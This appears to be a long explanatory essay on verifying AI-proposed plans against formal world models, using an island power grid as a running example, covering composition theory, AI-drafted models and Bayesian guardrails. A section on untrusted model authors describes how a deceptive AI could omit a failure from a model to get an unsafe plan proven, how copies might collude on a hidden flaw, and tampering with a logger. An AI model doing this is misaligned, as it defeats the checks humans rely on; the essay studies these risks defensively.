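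Switching between regimes can also create behaviour that neither regime has alone. Suppose x and y are disturbances in the voltage at the harbour and in the village. In regime A, each step sets x to 2y and y to 0. In regime B, each step sets y to 2x and x to 0. Either regime on its own removes any disturbance within two steps. But if the grid starts at (0, 1) and alternates between them, it goes to

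(2, 0), (0, 4), (8, 0), (0, 16)

and so on, doubling each time. A proof about each regime is therefore not enough. The verifier also has to consider the order and timing of the switches.

### Three relations between models

Large models also need simpler versions of their parts, so the call asks for a language for stating and verifying how two models are related.

| Relation | Example on the island | What a safety proof about the simpler or newer model establishes |
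|---|---|---|
| Exact simulation | A rewritten battery program that matches the old one step for step | The old program is safe too |
| Coarse-graining | Voltages merged into Normal, Stressed and Blackout | The detailed model is safe too, but a failed proof is inconclusive |
| Bounded approximation | A simulated voltage that is never more than 3 volts out | The detailed model is safe if the proof left a margin of 3 volts |

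Coarse-graining is the sound overapproximation that the engineers used when they merged voltages. A bounded approximation is often easier to obtain, because most simulations are slightly wrong in both directions. However, errors can grow as they pass from one part to the next. If each of ten models in a row doubles the error in its input, an error of 0.1 volts at the start becomes about 100 volts at the end. A limit on each part's error is therefore useful only with a limit on how much that part amplifies errors in its input.

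### Wiring and comparing

A large project needs to both join models and simplify them, and the two operations have to work together. Suppose one team replaces the detailed battery model with a coarser one, while another team connects the battery model to the grid model. The combined model should be a sound simplification of the detailed battery model connected to the grid model. If that holds automatically, nobody has to check the whole grid model again each time a team simplifies a part.

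David Jaz Myers developed double-categorical systems theory to provide rules of this kind, and leads one of ARIA's active theory projects on it. A double category has two kinds of arrow. In this theory, one kind represents wiring systems together and the other represents comparing them, and squares record when the two are compatible. The main law is that a grid of these squares gives the same result whether combined row by row or column by column.

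The theory is less settled for systems that involve chance. *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory* (Wang, 2025) builds a theory that tracks whole histories, because the probability of each state at each moment doesn't fully describe such a system. Suppose a switch has a one-half chance of being on at every hour. It might never change, change every hour, or be set by a fresh coin toss each hour. The hourly probabilities are the same in all three cases, but the chance that the switch stays in the same position from one hour to the next differs. One remaining gap is that the combined histories the theory produces for different lengths of time don't always agree.

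### Contracts between parts

Verifiers usually can't check a large system all at once. The standard remedy is assume-guarantee reasoning, which gives each part a contract stating what must be true of its surroundings and how the part will behave if those conditions hold.

Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, give this method a general mathematical form. A part has a state s, receives an input i, moves to a new state u(s, i) and shows an output v(s). Let φ be the condition that a state is safe, α the assumption about inputs and γ the guarantee about outputs. The part is certified if

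φ(s) and α(i) together imply φ(u(s, i)), and

φ(s) implies γ(v(s)).

This is the island's first certificate, the set I of safe states, plus an assumption about the outside world. To certify the whole system, a checker examines only how the parts connect. The parts' guarantees, plus any assumption about the world outside the whole system, must imply every part's assumptions. The parts' guarantees must also imply the whole system's guarantees.

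Suppose the grid's certificate assumes that the 100 households never draw more than 400 kilowatts in total. The household model guarantees this limit in normal times, but in a lockdown, when everyone is cooking and heating at home, it guarantees only that demand stays below 450 kilowatts. Both models may be correct, but the grid's certificate doesn't cover a lockdown, because demand could exceed 400 kilowatts. The check on the wiring would find this mismatch before a lockdown happened. The islanders could then fit the 4-kilowatt fuses or certify the grid for a higher demand.

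Contracts can also be circular, with the battery relying on the grid and the grid relying on the battery. This is valid here because each output depends only on the current state. If all the parts start in safe states, their current guarantees hold, so their current assumptions hold, and their next states are therefore safe as well. Without that step from one state to the next, the argument would not prove safety, because "each part is safe now if the other is" is also true of two parts that have already failed.

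Someone also has to design contracts that fit together. *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta, 2020) points out that this is much harder than using existing contracts, especially when the contracts are circular. For example, a contract may require more than any battery can deliver, or require so little of the battery that the grid can't meet its own guarantees.

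### When two stable parts are unstable together

Capucci and Myers extend contracts to differential equations through Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function measures how far a system is from rest, much like the energy of a weight on a spring with friction. If it always falls when nothing disturbs the system, the system settles, and engineers can prove this without solving the equations.

Suppose x is the harbour voltage's distance from its target, a is an outside disturbance, and a regulator makes

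dx/dt = −x + a.

Take V = x² as the Lyapunov function. Because 2ax is never more than x² + a²,

dV/dt = −2x² + 2ax ≤ −V + a².

So V falls whenever it is larger than a². The village has a similar regulator, but the harbour's voltage disturbs it with strength c, so dy/dt = −y + cx. With W = y², the same steps give dW/dt ≤ −W + c²V. Adding the two results gives

d(V + W)/dt ≤ −(1 − c²)V − W + a².

If c is 0.5, V + W is a certificate for both places together. Capucci and Myers call the term c²V slack, meaning the amount of V's decline that the connection uses up. Their rule requires that some of the decline remain. If c is 2, none remains and the check fails, although the voltages would still settle because the village merely follows the harbour. The engineers can fix this by using 8V + W instead, so a failed check may mean only that they chose the wrong certificate.

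A loop can be unstable even when each part is stable on its own. Let the village disturb the harbour as well, with strength b, and set b and c to 2. If both voltages are 1 volt too high, each regulator pulls its own voltage down at a rate of 1 while the other place pushes it up at a rate of 2. Both voltages rise, and they rise faster as they get higher. Yet each regulator would pass any test that held the other voltage still. For positive b and c, the two voltages settle exactly when bc is less than 1, and only then can the engineers find weights that combine V and W into a certificate.

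Capucci and Myers work through a simpler example, in which one system feeds another in sequence. Their paper is theoretical, and they leave practical software to future work.

### What runs today

The closest thing to working software for this vision is CatColab, a browser-based modelling tool developed by the Topos Institute, which does research in category theory. According to the institute's *CatColab*, the tool aims to let anyone contribute to a shared model in a language they are comfortable with, from plain words to partial differential equations. In May 2025 it was at an "early alpha stage", according to the institute's *Growing the Topos tech team* (2025).

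CatColab gained reusable parts in version 0.4. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) demonstrates them with foxes, rabbits and grass. The user draws a small diagram in which prey feed predators and predators eat prey. The larger model imports this diagram twice, once with foxes eating rabbits and once with rabbits eating grass, and the two copies share the rabbits. The diagram records only whether one population raises or lowers another.

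The same version supports Petri nets, which suit the island's repairs. A Petri net has places that hold tokens and transitions that move the tokens. A transition can happen only if every place that feeds it holds a token, so a repair can start only when a generator is broken and a crew is free. CatColab can simulate such a net, with or without randomness. It can also check whether the net can reach certain states from a given start, which is the tool's nearest equivalent to a safety proof. The main example is part of the pathway by which a bacterium breaks down glucose.

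Version 0.6, released in June, lets users join models in all of the tool's languages by sharing variables. They can also write their own differential equations, as long as these use only polynomials. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026) shows this by defining sine and cosine as one small model and importing them into a fictional system. More powerful simulations, of many individual agents or of quantities that vary across space, are still planned. The service meant to run them so far supports only a proof-of-concept analysis that turns a diagram into a table. Topos Institute had announced no later version by late October.

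These examples have only a few variables, and each joins models written in the same language. None connects a queue to a differential equation, which even a model of the island would need. They show that the mathematics can run as software, but they provide little evidence about modelling a national grid. Wang likewise calls the use of such modelling for safer AI "still hypothetical".

The fox example also shows a limit of joining models by shared variables. Each model contributes a term to the equation for the rabbits' growth, and the software adds the terms. But rabbits that hide from foxes also eat less grass. Neither the fox-and-rabbit model nor the rabbit-and-grass model includes that effect, so the combined model would leave it out even if both models were good.

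### Keeping proofs up to date

Rechecking every proof every time a solar panel is added would soon become impractical. ARIA therefore wants a store that keeps all versions of the models, specifications and proofs, and rechecks only what a change affects.

Contracts make this possible in principle. If the islanders buy a new battery that meets the old battery's contract, they need only a new certificate for the battery. If the new battery guarantees less, the store also has to check the parts that relied on the missing guarantee. If one of those parts can no longer meet its own contract, the store has to check the parts that rely on it too. A well-designed set of contracts stops this spread early, but a change to something that every part relies on, such as the grid's frequency, would still mean rechecking them all.

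Merging two people's changes is harder. Suppose the generators can supply 500 kilowatts and the households draw at most 400. One engineer adds a ferry charger that uses 80, bringing demand to 480. Another, working on a separate copy, retires a 60-kilowatt generator, cutting supply to 440. Each copy is safe, but in the merged model demand can exceed supply by 40 kilowatts. Ordinary version control for software compares lines of text, so it would report no conflict if the engineers had edited different files.

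In Ammann's plan, the store would hold models as structured objects, and a merge conflict would identify the constraint that failed. The store could also reject changes that lack a valid proof. Many AI agents would work on their own copies at once, so checking would have to be fast and run in parallel. The programme asked software teams to start on the store in mid-2025. ARIA's call gave them a year to work out the detailed requirements before a decision on whether to continue. In May 2026, Ammann still described the store as a list of desired features. CatColab keeps a history of edits, with timestamps and an undo button, but this falls well short of rechecking proofs.

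### When safeguards fail together

Suppose the island backs up its main generator with a spare generator and a reserve of charge in the battery. Each backup fails 1% of the times it is needed. The chance that both fail together also depends on how correlated their failures are, which can't be worked out from the two failure rates.

If the failures are independent, the chance is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. But a lockdown could cause both, because the repair crew stays at home and the extra demand drains the battery. Suppose lockdowns are behind a tenth of each safeguard's failures, and that in those cases both safeguards fail together. The remaining failures are independent, so the chance is

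0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011,

about eleven times as high. If the engineers know nothing about how the failures are related, every failure of one could coincide with a failure of the other, and the chance could be as high as 0.01.

| What the engineers assume | Both of two safeguards fail | All of three safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| One shared cause behind a tenth of each one's failures | 0.0011 | 0.0010 |
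| Nothing about dependence | At most 0.01 | At most 0.01 |

If the engineers assume that safeguards fail independently, adding a third of the same quality makes the system look a hundred times safer, but it adds almost no protection if a lockdown disables all three. If the limit on the probability of losing both of two safeguards were 0.001, the islanders' pair would pass only if the engineers assumed independence.

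This assumption can enter unnoticed through the mathematics of composition. When Capucci and Myers run two random systems side by side, they combine the probabilities as if the systems were independent. Wang makes the weaker assumption that two connected parts share nothing beyond what passes through their interface, and calls it a "modelling hypothesis". It would fail on the island if the modellers connected the lockdown to household demand, as in Dalrymple's example, but forgot the repair crew.

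The best remedy is to include the lockdown in the model and connect it to both safeguards. The engineers can then treat the remaining failures as independent, if they share no other cause. This works only for causes that somebody has thought of. To allow for the rest, a cautious verifier can take the set of all joint distributions that match the two failure rates (a credal set) and assume the worst one. That keeps the proof sound, but the second safeguard then doesn't lower the calculated risk.

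The engineers could use data to justify a lower figure, but they would need many trials. To reject a joint failure rate of 0.0011 with a 5% risk of error, they would need about 2,700 independent trials of both safeguards with no joint failures. To reject a rate of 0.0001, they would need about 30,000. The trials would also have to include lockdowns as often as real emergencies do.

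## Models drafted by AI systems for experts to correct

Even the small island needs models of its voltage, battery software, repair crew, households and clinic, and a national grid would need thousands of such models. Dalrymple wanted AI systems to draft them and experts to correct them. AI systems can already write models that run, and some that forecast very well. It is much less clear whether they can write models that correctly predict the effects of actions nobody has tried, as a safety proof requires.

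### From a manual to a model

Suppose a grid engineer wants a model of the battery. The work might go like this.

1. The engineer gives an AI system the battery's manual, a year of meter readings, and a note of anything the documents leave out, such as "below 10% charge it shuts itself down".
2. The system lists the quantities that matter and draws a diagram of which ones affect which, with a source for each link. The engineer can correct the diagram before there is any code.
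3. The system turns the diagram into something a computer can run. This could be a probabilistic program, which is ordinary code plus random draws, written so that software can estimate the unknown values from data. It could also be a planning description, which lists what each action requires and what it changes.
4. The system runs the model, repairs any errors and compares the results with the meter readings.
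5. Where they differ, the system proposes a change. The engineer accepts it, rejects it or explains what the battery is really doing, and the cycle repeats.

In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple listed seven tasks for AI systems in this kind of work.

| Task | Example on the island |
|---|---|
| Extract physical parameters from spreadsheets, engineering drawings and charts | Read a cable's length off a drawing |
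| Propose how to use the parameters to fill in a set of connected probabilistic models | Use the length in the voltage model |
| Propose corrections that make the data consistent and plausible | Query a night when the solar panels recorded full output |
| Help update a model from measurements of a working system | Lower the battery's capacity as it ages |
| Discuss parts of the model with people or other AI systems, as programmers review code | Ask why the model has only one repair crew |
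| Extract mathematical models from scientific papers | Copy a published equation for battery wear |
| Conjecture models from data alone | Suggest that two generators share a fuel line |

In ARIA's 2025 call for the machine-learning area, which it later cancelled, Dalrymple asked that the resulting model be one that people can audit, that agrees with current science, and that predicts the effects of any relevant intervention. The last requirement is the hardest to test, because the data cover only interventions that somebody has made.

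### Planning descriptions that run but misstate the task

Many of the measurements so far concern PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL domain lists the possible actions, with the preconditions and effects of each. A PDDL problem adds the objects, the starting state and the goal, and a program called a planner looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. For the island's battery, "discharge" should require a charge above 10%. If a draft omits this precondition, the file is still valid and the planner still finds a plan, but the plan fails when the battery is low. The island's first table had the same kind of mistake.

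In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) supplied the domain and asked a language model to write only the problem. A draft passed if it was valid PDDL, fitted the domain, had a solution that a separate validator accepted, and satisfied an AI critic that compared it with the original description. If it failed, the language model got comments and up to two more attempts. The researchers then compared the drafts with curated reference files and found that passing the checks was sometimes a poor guide to matching the reference. The references were hardest to match in problems with time or numerical quantities, such as a battery's charge. Most of the experiments used the small model GPT-4.1 mini, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern. Some mismatches may be harmless, since there is often more than one right way to describe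 a task. But they arose even though the problems were small, typically with about ten objects, and the domain, the hardest part of the world model to write, was supplied.

Translating a goal on its own is easier. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on goals that video game testers had written in informal language. All six were right more than 92% of the time, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. That is good enough for a tester who can try again. But if a safety specification had ten clauses of similar difficulty, and errors were independent, a system with 96% accuracy would get all ten right only about 66% of the time.

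Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *PDDLCoder*. The AI system had to write both the domain and the problem from a description that left out all preconditions and effects. It could run a planner and revise its files repeatedly, up to a limit of 50 steps. The researchers then tested the resulting plans in simulations that the system could not access while it worked, and the plans succeeded in 89.6% of 106 problems. Earlier methods of writing PDDL, which the researchers adapted for the test, reached at most 45.3%, and language models that planned without a formal model reached at most 74.5%.

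This is strong evidence that the drafts were useful, but a successful plan tests only the actions in that plan. In one of the test domains, a robot arm sorts rings on pegs, and drafts often let it take a ring from underneath another. A plan without that move would still succeed. A safety proof also depends on how the model describes all the other actions, and Laule and colleagues do not claim that their drafts are equivalent to the originals.

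*Text2World* looked at the contents of the drafts directly. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Text2World*, had 16 language models write PDDL domains and compared each precondition and effect with the original. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a draft's conditions that are correct (P) with the share of the correct conditions that the draft contains (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored below 60% on both preconditions and effects, and most errors came from leaving out something essential. Reporting syntax errors back to the models made many more files valid (72.3% instead of 48.5% for GPT-4o mini), but a syntax checker can't detect a missing precondition. Later that year, *Agent2World* (2025) reached an F1 score of 69.6 on the same benchmark with a single agent, compared with 60.1 for a method that relied on correcting syntax errors. It also found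 that the drafts whose text most resembled the originals were valid less than half the time.

These models are old now, and current ones probably score higher. But the F1 score would be a poor guide to safety even if it were close to 100%. Suppose the correct description of "discharge" has four preconditions. A draft with three of them scores 86% and could lead the verifier to approve a plan that discharges an empty battery. A draft with all four plus an unnecessary fifth scores only slightly higher, at 89%, even though its only fault is that it rules out some harmless plans.

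### Good forecasts from wrong causes

AI systems do very well when the aim is to predict. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, a computer scores each version, and a search procedure chooses which version to rewrite next. One task was to forecast weekly COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories up to three weeks ahead. The benchmark was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) forecast, which combines the work of dozens of expert teams. On a score that penalises both inaccuracy and misplaced confidence, the AI-written forecasts had an average error of 26, compared with 29 for the CDC's.

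The test covered the 2024–25 season retrospectively, but the system chose each model using only earlier data. Fourteen of its forecasting strategies beat the CDC's combined forecast in a shorter comparison. Most of the fourteen were hybrids of two existing methods, and the two most common ingredients were a seasonal average and a projection of recent trends. Neither requires a theory of how infections spread. They work well while the future resembles the past, but they can't show what a new lockdown would do. Aygün and colleagues distinguish this kind of prediction from science that reasons about causes.

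*Agentic Framework for Epidemiological Modeling* (Datta, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes EPIAGENT, a system that tries to get a model's causal structure right before fitting it to data. EPIAGENT reads a description of a scenario, looks up relevant passages in epidemiology textbooks, and draws a diagram of how people move between states such as susceptible, infectious and recovered. Other AI modules check the diagram for errors, such as deaths among people who were never infected. The system then writes a simulator and fits it to data. Finally, it checks the results, because fitting alone could produce a model that matches the data closely but has a negative number of infected people.

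When Datta and colleagues removed the check on diagrams, the wrong diagrams led to wrong projections in over 87% of cases. The remaining cases are more worrying for a safety proof because, in some of them, the fitting process had compensated for the mistake by adjusting other numbers, so the curves looked right even though the model had the wrong causes.

One of the mistakes they describe is leaving out the loss of immunity. In the simplest model with that loss, S, I and R are the shares of people who are susceptible, infectious and recovered. Let β be the rate of transmission, γ the rate of recovery and ω the rate at which recovered people lose their immunity. Infections hold steady when each infectious person infects exactly one other, which requires S = γ/β, and when people lose immunity as fast as others gain it, which requires ωR = γI. Since the three shares add up to 1,

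I = ω(1 − γ/β) / (γ + ω).

With β = 2, γ = 1 and ω = 0.02 per week, I is just under 1%, so about 98 people in a town of 10,000 are infectious at any time. In a model without the loss of immunity (ω = 0), the epidemic dies out. The two models give almost the same curve in the first few weeks, so a hospital that chose between them by their fit to early data could easily plan for the epidemic to end when it will actually continue.

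With its checks in place, EPIAGENT projected fewer infections when vaccination increased and more when a variant escaped immunity. Nobody had programmed these responses by hand. This is encouraging, but it tests only the direction of each effect, and a limit on the probability of harm depends on the size of the effects.

### What experts have accepted

A draft can run and predict well even if no expert would rely on it. Researchers have measured whether experts would rely on drafts much less often than whether the drafts run and predict well. Experts in the study by Aygün and colleagues read many of the programs, but mainly to confirm that they followed the requested method. In EPIAGENT, the reviewers were AI modules.

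An AI reviewer may be a poor substitute for a person. Hu and colleagues asked people and a language model to look for errors in the same AI-written domains. Agreement between the people and the model was 0.10, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. If two reviewers each approved 80% of drafts, for example, they would agree on 68% of them by chance, and a score of 0.10 would mean they agreed on about 71%. The test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the result may not apply to today's AI reviewers.

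The largest attempt to build such tools for experts was probably ASKEM (Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction and Modeling), a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, which chose the teams in September 2022 (DARPA, 2022). In *Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction and Modeling*, DARPA complained that scientists build and check models slowly by hand, and that the assumptions and choices behind a model get lost. The new tools were meant to let experts maintain, reuse and adapt large collections of models, and trace each part back to its source. ASKEM also funded research on single steps of the process, including *Variable Extraction for Model Recovery in Scientific Literature* (2024). There seems to be no public evaluation of how often experts accepted the drafts, so ASKEM is better evidence that modellers wanted these tools than that the tools worked.

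Tracing an assumption to its source helps only if the AI system read the source correctly. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) measured how accurately language models extract facts from papers about disease models. Accuracy was 79% to 89% on whether a model's code was available, but only 54% to 71% on what the authors said about evaluating their model, which would matter most to an expert deciding how far to trust a published equation.

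Some modellers are already learning to work this way. At the November 2026 *Hackathon* run by AMMnet, a network of malaria modellers, participants used OpenAI's Codex to forecast a real measles outbreak. They had the first eight observations, taken two weeks apart, and had to predict the next eight. They could consider up to three models, and had to review the code and question the assumptions. This was a training session, so it didn't measure how many mistakes they caught.

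### Does AI help less with models than with proofs?

Dickson argued in 2024 that AI would help much more with proofs than with modelling, the earlier and harder step. Experts had already spent something like millions of hours modelling physics and biology, so Dickson doubted that adding many expert-level AI systems would change much in the near term, and thought that much stronger systems would come too late to help.

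Dickson was right to expect progress on proofs. Omohundro replied at the time that specialists expected AI systems to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and the leading systems have since passed that level. But Dickson seems to have underestimated how much AI would help with modelling. *EpidemIQs* (2025) describes a team of AI agents that turns a question about an epidemic into a complete research paper, including the mathematics and simulations. By the paper's own estimate, one run does work that would take a person about 38 hours. Aygün and colleagues report that their system cut the time needed to explore a set of ideas from weeks or months to hours or days. Using a stronger language model also improved the results, lowering the error on a flu forecasting task from 84 with Gemini 3 Flash to 61 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

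A computer can check the result in each of these successes, as it can with a proof. A system can try hundreds of versions of a forecasting program and keep the one that scores best. Aygün and colleagues expect the fastest progress in fields where machines can score the solutions. But nobody can score a model this way on untried actions, such as charging the battery on a stressed grid.

It is therefore better to classify tasks by whether a computer can check the work than by whether they involve proofs or models. Dickson's conclusion still holds for the hardest cases, such as the effect of a new virus on the human body, where the main problem is a lack of measurements. For a power grid, the equations are in textbooks and the difficulty is the number of parts, so AI systems could save experts a great deal of time.

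### An author nobody has reason to trust

If an AI system writes the world model, its mistakes can pass straight into the safety guarantee. In this architecture, the prover doesn't need to be trusted because a small program can check every proof, but no comparable program can check whether a model is true. Measurements can reveal errors in a model, though one that agrees with the measurements so far may still be wrong about other things.

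The problem is worse if the same system also proposes the plans. Suppose it has learned, wrongly, that batteries deliver full power until they are empty. It writes this into the model and then proposes a controller that relies on full power from the last 10% of the charge. The proof succeeds because the controller and the model contain the same error. If someone else had written the model, the controller's error would probably have made the proof fail.

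A deceptive system could do the same on purpose. It could omit an unusual grid failure from the model and later propose a plan that causes it. The proof would still pass the checker, because it would be valid in the model.

Model errors can favour the proposer even when it has no bad intentions and did not help write the model. Suppose the limit on the chance of a blackout is 1%, and the proposer searches through 1,000 controllers that all have a true chance of 2%. The model gives the correct figure for 995 of them but puts the other five below 1%. The verifier rejects the 995 and approves the five, so the search returns one of those. Every approved controller is unsafe, even though the model was right about 99.5% of the candidates. A more powerful search is more likely to find the model's errors.

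High average accuracy is therefore weak protection. Scores such as 89.6% for plans or 96% for goals come from tests in which nothing was searching for the model's errors. A proposer would, in effect, search for those errors even if it was only looking for good controllers.

### Separate authors, several drafts and an expert's signature

The simplest precaution is to use one system to write the model and another to propose the plans. In the 2025 call, Dalrymple planned for AI assistants no more capable than people to help experts write the model. A far more capable system, kept in a secure box, would search for solutions and proofs. A weaker system is less able to hide a subtle flaw in the model from the experts. It is also less likely to foresee what the stronger system might exploit.

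However, the author and the proposer might both be copies of one frontier model, since the plan was to train copies for different jobs. Copies have mostly the same knowledge and gaps, so the proposer could have the same false belief about batteries as the author. Two deceptive copies might even settle on the same hidden flaw without communicating, because each could predict what the other would do. A model from a different developer would be a better author, though developers train on much of the same text.

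A second precaution is to get several drafts. Suppose each draft has a 20% chance of omitting a particular way for the grid to fail. If the drafts are independent, three of them will all omit it 0.8% of the time. But if half of those omissions come from a gap that all the drafts share, all three will omit it about 10% of the time, and a fourth draft would barely help. Three drafts from one language model asked the same question will probably share gaps in this way. It would be better to vary the evidence too, with one draft based on the manuals, one on the meter readings and one on interviews with the repair crew.

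The drafts then have to become one model. Averaging works well for forecasts, as the CDC's combined forecast shows, but for a safety proof an average or a majority vote could discard the one draft that remembered the empty battery. If the drafts use the same list of states and no probabilities, the engineers can instead allow everything that any draft allows. With F₁, F₂ and F₃ as the three drafts' tables of possible next states,

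F(s, a) = F₁(s, a) ∪ F₂(s, a) ∪ F₃(s, a).

The combined table is sound if each thing the grid can do appears in at least one draft, even if every draft is wrong somewhere. A dishonest AI system can use its draft to add outcomes to the table but not to remove any, so it can't get an unsafe plan approved. But it could make the table too cautious by adding Blackout to every cell except the ones its own plan uses, which could leave that plan as the only one the verifier accepts. The islanders could notice this by checking which outcomes appear in only one draft. The method also fails if every draft leaves out a relevant quantity, such as the battery's charge, because then no cell can depend on it.

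AI critics also need to be independent. Rosa and colleagues used the same language model as writer and critic, which makes shared mistakes more likely. The critic in Laule and colleagues' system saw the description and the plan but not the PDDL files, so that how the draft was written would not influence its judgement. An engineer could do something similar by writing down what the battery should do in ten difficult situations before reading the draft.

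The third precaution is to have an expert sign the model. An expert can know things that no document contains, and the islanders can hold the expert responsible if the model is wrong. The expert's knowledge matters most where all the drafts share a gap, because the repair crew may have seen a failure that never reached the training text. But a signature is only as reliable as the expert's review, and faster drafting gives each expert more to review. Where experts can't keep up, it would be safer to let the unreviewed cells allow every outcome than to fill them with an AI system's best guess. The verifier would then approve only plans that stay within the part of the model somebody has checked.

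## Learning a distribution over theories from data

If engineers allow everything that any draft allows, a draft that fits the meter readings badly has as much influence on the result as one that fits them well. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, would instead keep many candidate theories, use data to update the weight given to each, and block an action if any still-plausible theory predicts harm. The right theory has to be among the candidates, but nobody has to identify it in advance.

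### Updating the island's two theories

A theory here is a full set of probabilities for what the engineers might observe. Each theory τ starts with a prior weight P(τ). Once the engineers have data D, Bayes' rule gives its new weight, called the posterior:

P(τ | D) = P(τ) P(D | τ) / Σ P(τ′) P(D | τ′).

P(D | τ) is the probability of the data if τ is true, and the sum runs over all the candidates.

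Under the islanders' theory A, a Normal grid becomes Stressed in 5% of hours, and under theory B in 10%. Suppose the theories start equal, and in 100 hours in Normal the grid moves to Stressed nine times. This record is

(0.10/0.05)⁹ × (0.90/0.95)⁹¹ ≈ 3.7

times as likely under B as under A, so B now has a weight of about 0.79. Averaging the three-hour blackout risks, 0.0012 under A and 0.0094 under B, with the new weights gives about 0.0077.

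With a limit of 0.008, a rule based on the average risk would let the controller run, even though the risk is above the limit under the more likely theory. A cautious rule based on the worst plausible theory would block it, because the risk under that theory is 0.0094.

### Why the cautious rule can give a guarantee

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare the candidate theories to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. The others could outvote that member, but the most pessimistic member's estimate of harm can never be lower than the correct member's. The difficulty is deciding which theories are plausible enough to count.

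Let h(τ) be the chance that an action causes harm under theory τ, and let τ* be the true theory. Their first result assumes that the observations are independent and all come from the same distribution, that no two candidates are identical, and that τ* has a prior weight above zero. The weight of τ* then tends to 1 as data accumulate. The rule picks the theory τ̃ with the largest product of weight and harm, P(τ | D) h(τ). Once τ* has more weight than any other theory,

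P(τ* | D) h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ̃ | D) h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ* | D) h(τ*).

The first step holds because τ* has the most weight, and the second because τ̃ has the largest product. Dividing by P(τ* | D) gives h(τ̃) ≥ h(τ*), so the true risk is no higher than the risk the rule computes.

But nobody can tell when τ* has taken the lead. If B is true, the grid still has a 1.5% chance of going its first 40 Normal hours without stress, in which case the rule would pick A and report a risk of 0.0012.

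The second result holds from the start and doesn't need independent observations. The argument has four steps.

1. If τ* is true, the quantity 1/P(τ* | D) does not rise on average. Suppose B is true and the theories start equal, so the quantity is 2. After one hour it falls to 1.5 if the grid becomes Stressed (a 10% chance) and otherwise rises to about 2.06. The average is still 2.
2. A positive quantity that does not rise on average has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of τ* never falls below δ times its prior.
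3. Rank the theories by weight. Keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. If α is less than δP(τ*), the true theory stays in this set whenever step 2 holds.
4. The highest risk in the set is then at least the true risk, for every action and at every moment.

On the island, α = 0.02 is small enough for a 95% guarantee, because δP(τ*) = 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025.

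| Record of Normal hours | Weight of B | Average risk | Cautious risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.0053 | 0.0094 |
| 100 hours, 9 moves to Stressed | 0.79 | 0.0077 | 0.0094 |
| 100 hours, 5 moves | 0.16 | 0.0025 | 0.0094 |
| 300 hours, 15 moves | 0.007 | 0.0013 | 0.0012 |

The cautious figure can fall as evidence comes in, unlike a fixed range. In the last row, B has dropped out of the set, so the cautious figure is slightly below the average.

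Caution becomes excessive when there are many candidate theories. With a million theories of equal prior weight, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 1 in 20 million. A far-fetched theory under which discharging the battery is disastrous could then block the controller for a long time. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems.

The set can also help against tampering. Suppose one theory predicts real blackouts and another predicts only the blackouts that the island's logger records. While the logger works, both fit the data equally well, so if α is small enough, both will very probably stay in the set. If tampering with the logger counts as harm under the first theory, the rule can block the first attempt to tamper.

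### An experiment with exploding levers

The 2024 paper tests these rules in a game with ten levers. Each lever has ten yes-or-no features that the player can see, and a hidden list determines which features count toward the reward. The reward for a pull is the number of listed features the lever has, plus random noise. If the reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the levers with the highest average reward are also the most dangerous. The player starts with equal weight on each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists and updates the weights after every pull. A guardrail blocks any lever whose estimated chance of explosion is above a chosen limit.

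Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 games of up to 25 pulls. With α close to 0, the guardrail prevented nearly all explosions but blocked almost every lever, so the player earned little. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. For values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged over the theories, and sometimes did worse on both safety and reward.

The theorem gives no guarantee at those middle values. Each list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so the guaranteed probability is above zero only when α is below about 0.001. With large values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk from levers that had a 50% chance of exploding.

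Even a guardrail given the hidden list allowed many explosions when the risk limit was 10% per pull. If every pull carried that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls would be 93%. A limit for each action therefore has to be much stricter than the limit for a whole deployment.

The experiment shows that the trade-off exists even when the true theory is on the list and a computer can calculate every weight exactly. Neither condition would hold for a realistic world model.

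### Approximating the posterior

Ten quantities can be connected in about 4 × 10¹⁸ different causal diagrams, and the sum in Bayes' rule would run over all of them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests two ways to approximate the result.

A generative flow network is a neural network that builds a theory step by step, for example by adding one arrow at a time to a diagram. Training adjusts the network until its chance of producing a theory is proportional to that theory's prior weight times P(D | τ). Because only the proportions matter, training doesn't require calculating the sum over all theories.

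Sequential Monte Carlo keeps a large sample of candidate theories. As data arrive, the program reweights each candidate by how well it predicted the new data, then copies candidates with high weights and drops those with low weights. A neural network can generate candidates for the sampler and be trained on the sampler's results.

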